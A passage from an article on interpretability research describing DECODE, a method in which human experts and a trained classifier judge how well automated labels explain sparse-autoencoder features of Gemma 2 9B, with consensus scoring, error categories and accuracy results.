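and the feature's consensus score is the sum of its group scores divided by 3. Suppose two explainers write only "buffers" and the third writes "buffers" and "television". The group for buffers has n = 3 and w = 2.5, so it scores 2.5, and "television" scores 0 because only one explainer mentioned it. The consensus is 2.5 / 3, or about 0.83.

If all three explainers had written only "buffers", the consensus would be 1, even for a feature that responds to the letters *buff*. To guard against such shared biases, Kim and colleagues also show three scores for each label, although one of the explainers is the judge for two of those scores.

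An expert works through three stages. In the first, the expert compares pairs of features with similar directions and looks for *incoherent splitting*, where two features divide one concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature was active on words beginning with *sta*, except *state*, and another was active only on *state*. The label about *state* was accurate, and an expert found the fault only by reading the two sets of passages side by side. In the second stage, the expert decides whether each remaining feature is *well-explained*, and in the third, the expert says what went wrong with those that aren't. The labels may have *missed syntax*, such as a shared spelling, or *missed context*, such as a topic or tone. Otherwise the problem is *noisy activation*, where the passages have no common pattern.

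DECODE suggests which features to inspect and trains a classifier to extend the expert's decisions to the rest. Three experts each spent about two hours on a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. They gave 88, 85 and 106 features a final category by hand, less than 1% of the total. These are the results after the classifier had labelled the remainder:

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
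|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well-explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

The finer categories are much less certain than the overall finding that most failures come from the features. The second expert's count of 1,187 cases of missed syntax started from six hand-labelled features, and the first expert's count of 731 cases of missed context started from two.

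To measure accuracy, one of the researchers prepared reference labels for the 233 features that at least one expert had categorized by hand. This researcher consulted explanations from Claude Opus 4.8 before deciding on the labels, so they reflect both human and machine judgment. The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. A category's F1 score combines the share of features assigned to it that belong there with the share of features belonging there that were assigned to it. A perfect score is 1.

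| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automated scores with fixed thresholds | 0.36 |
| One expert and the classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts and the classifier | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts | 0.62 |
| One expert's hand labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One classifier's labels only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

The result for three experts comes mostly from wider coverage rather than consensus. Every feature in the reference set had a hand label from at least one expert, so the group never needed the classifier for those features. Over the three sessions, replacing the classifier's labels with hand labels produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, while majority voting added nine. The other 16,151 features had no hand labels of this kind, so the group's score provides little information about them.

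Experts and automated scoring made different mistakes. Automated scoring identified only 10% of the noisy features, compared with 67% to 87% in the experts' sessions. But it identified 84% of the well-explained features, compared with only 55% to 75% in the experts' sessions. The experts also differed in how strict they were, and their kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.66.

The second expert read the explainers' shared phrases before looking at the passages. For one feature the phrase was "missing", and the expert rejected the labels after finding few matches. The expert later noticed wording such as "citation omitted" and reversed that decision, along with decisions on two other features. The experts who looked at the passages first did not reverse any decisions in this way. With only three people the evidence is weak, but it suggests that where a hypothesis comes from can matter if the person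 testing it has already seen it. Kim and colleagues recommend that such systems make experts examine the passages before seeing the shared phrases.
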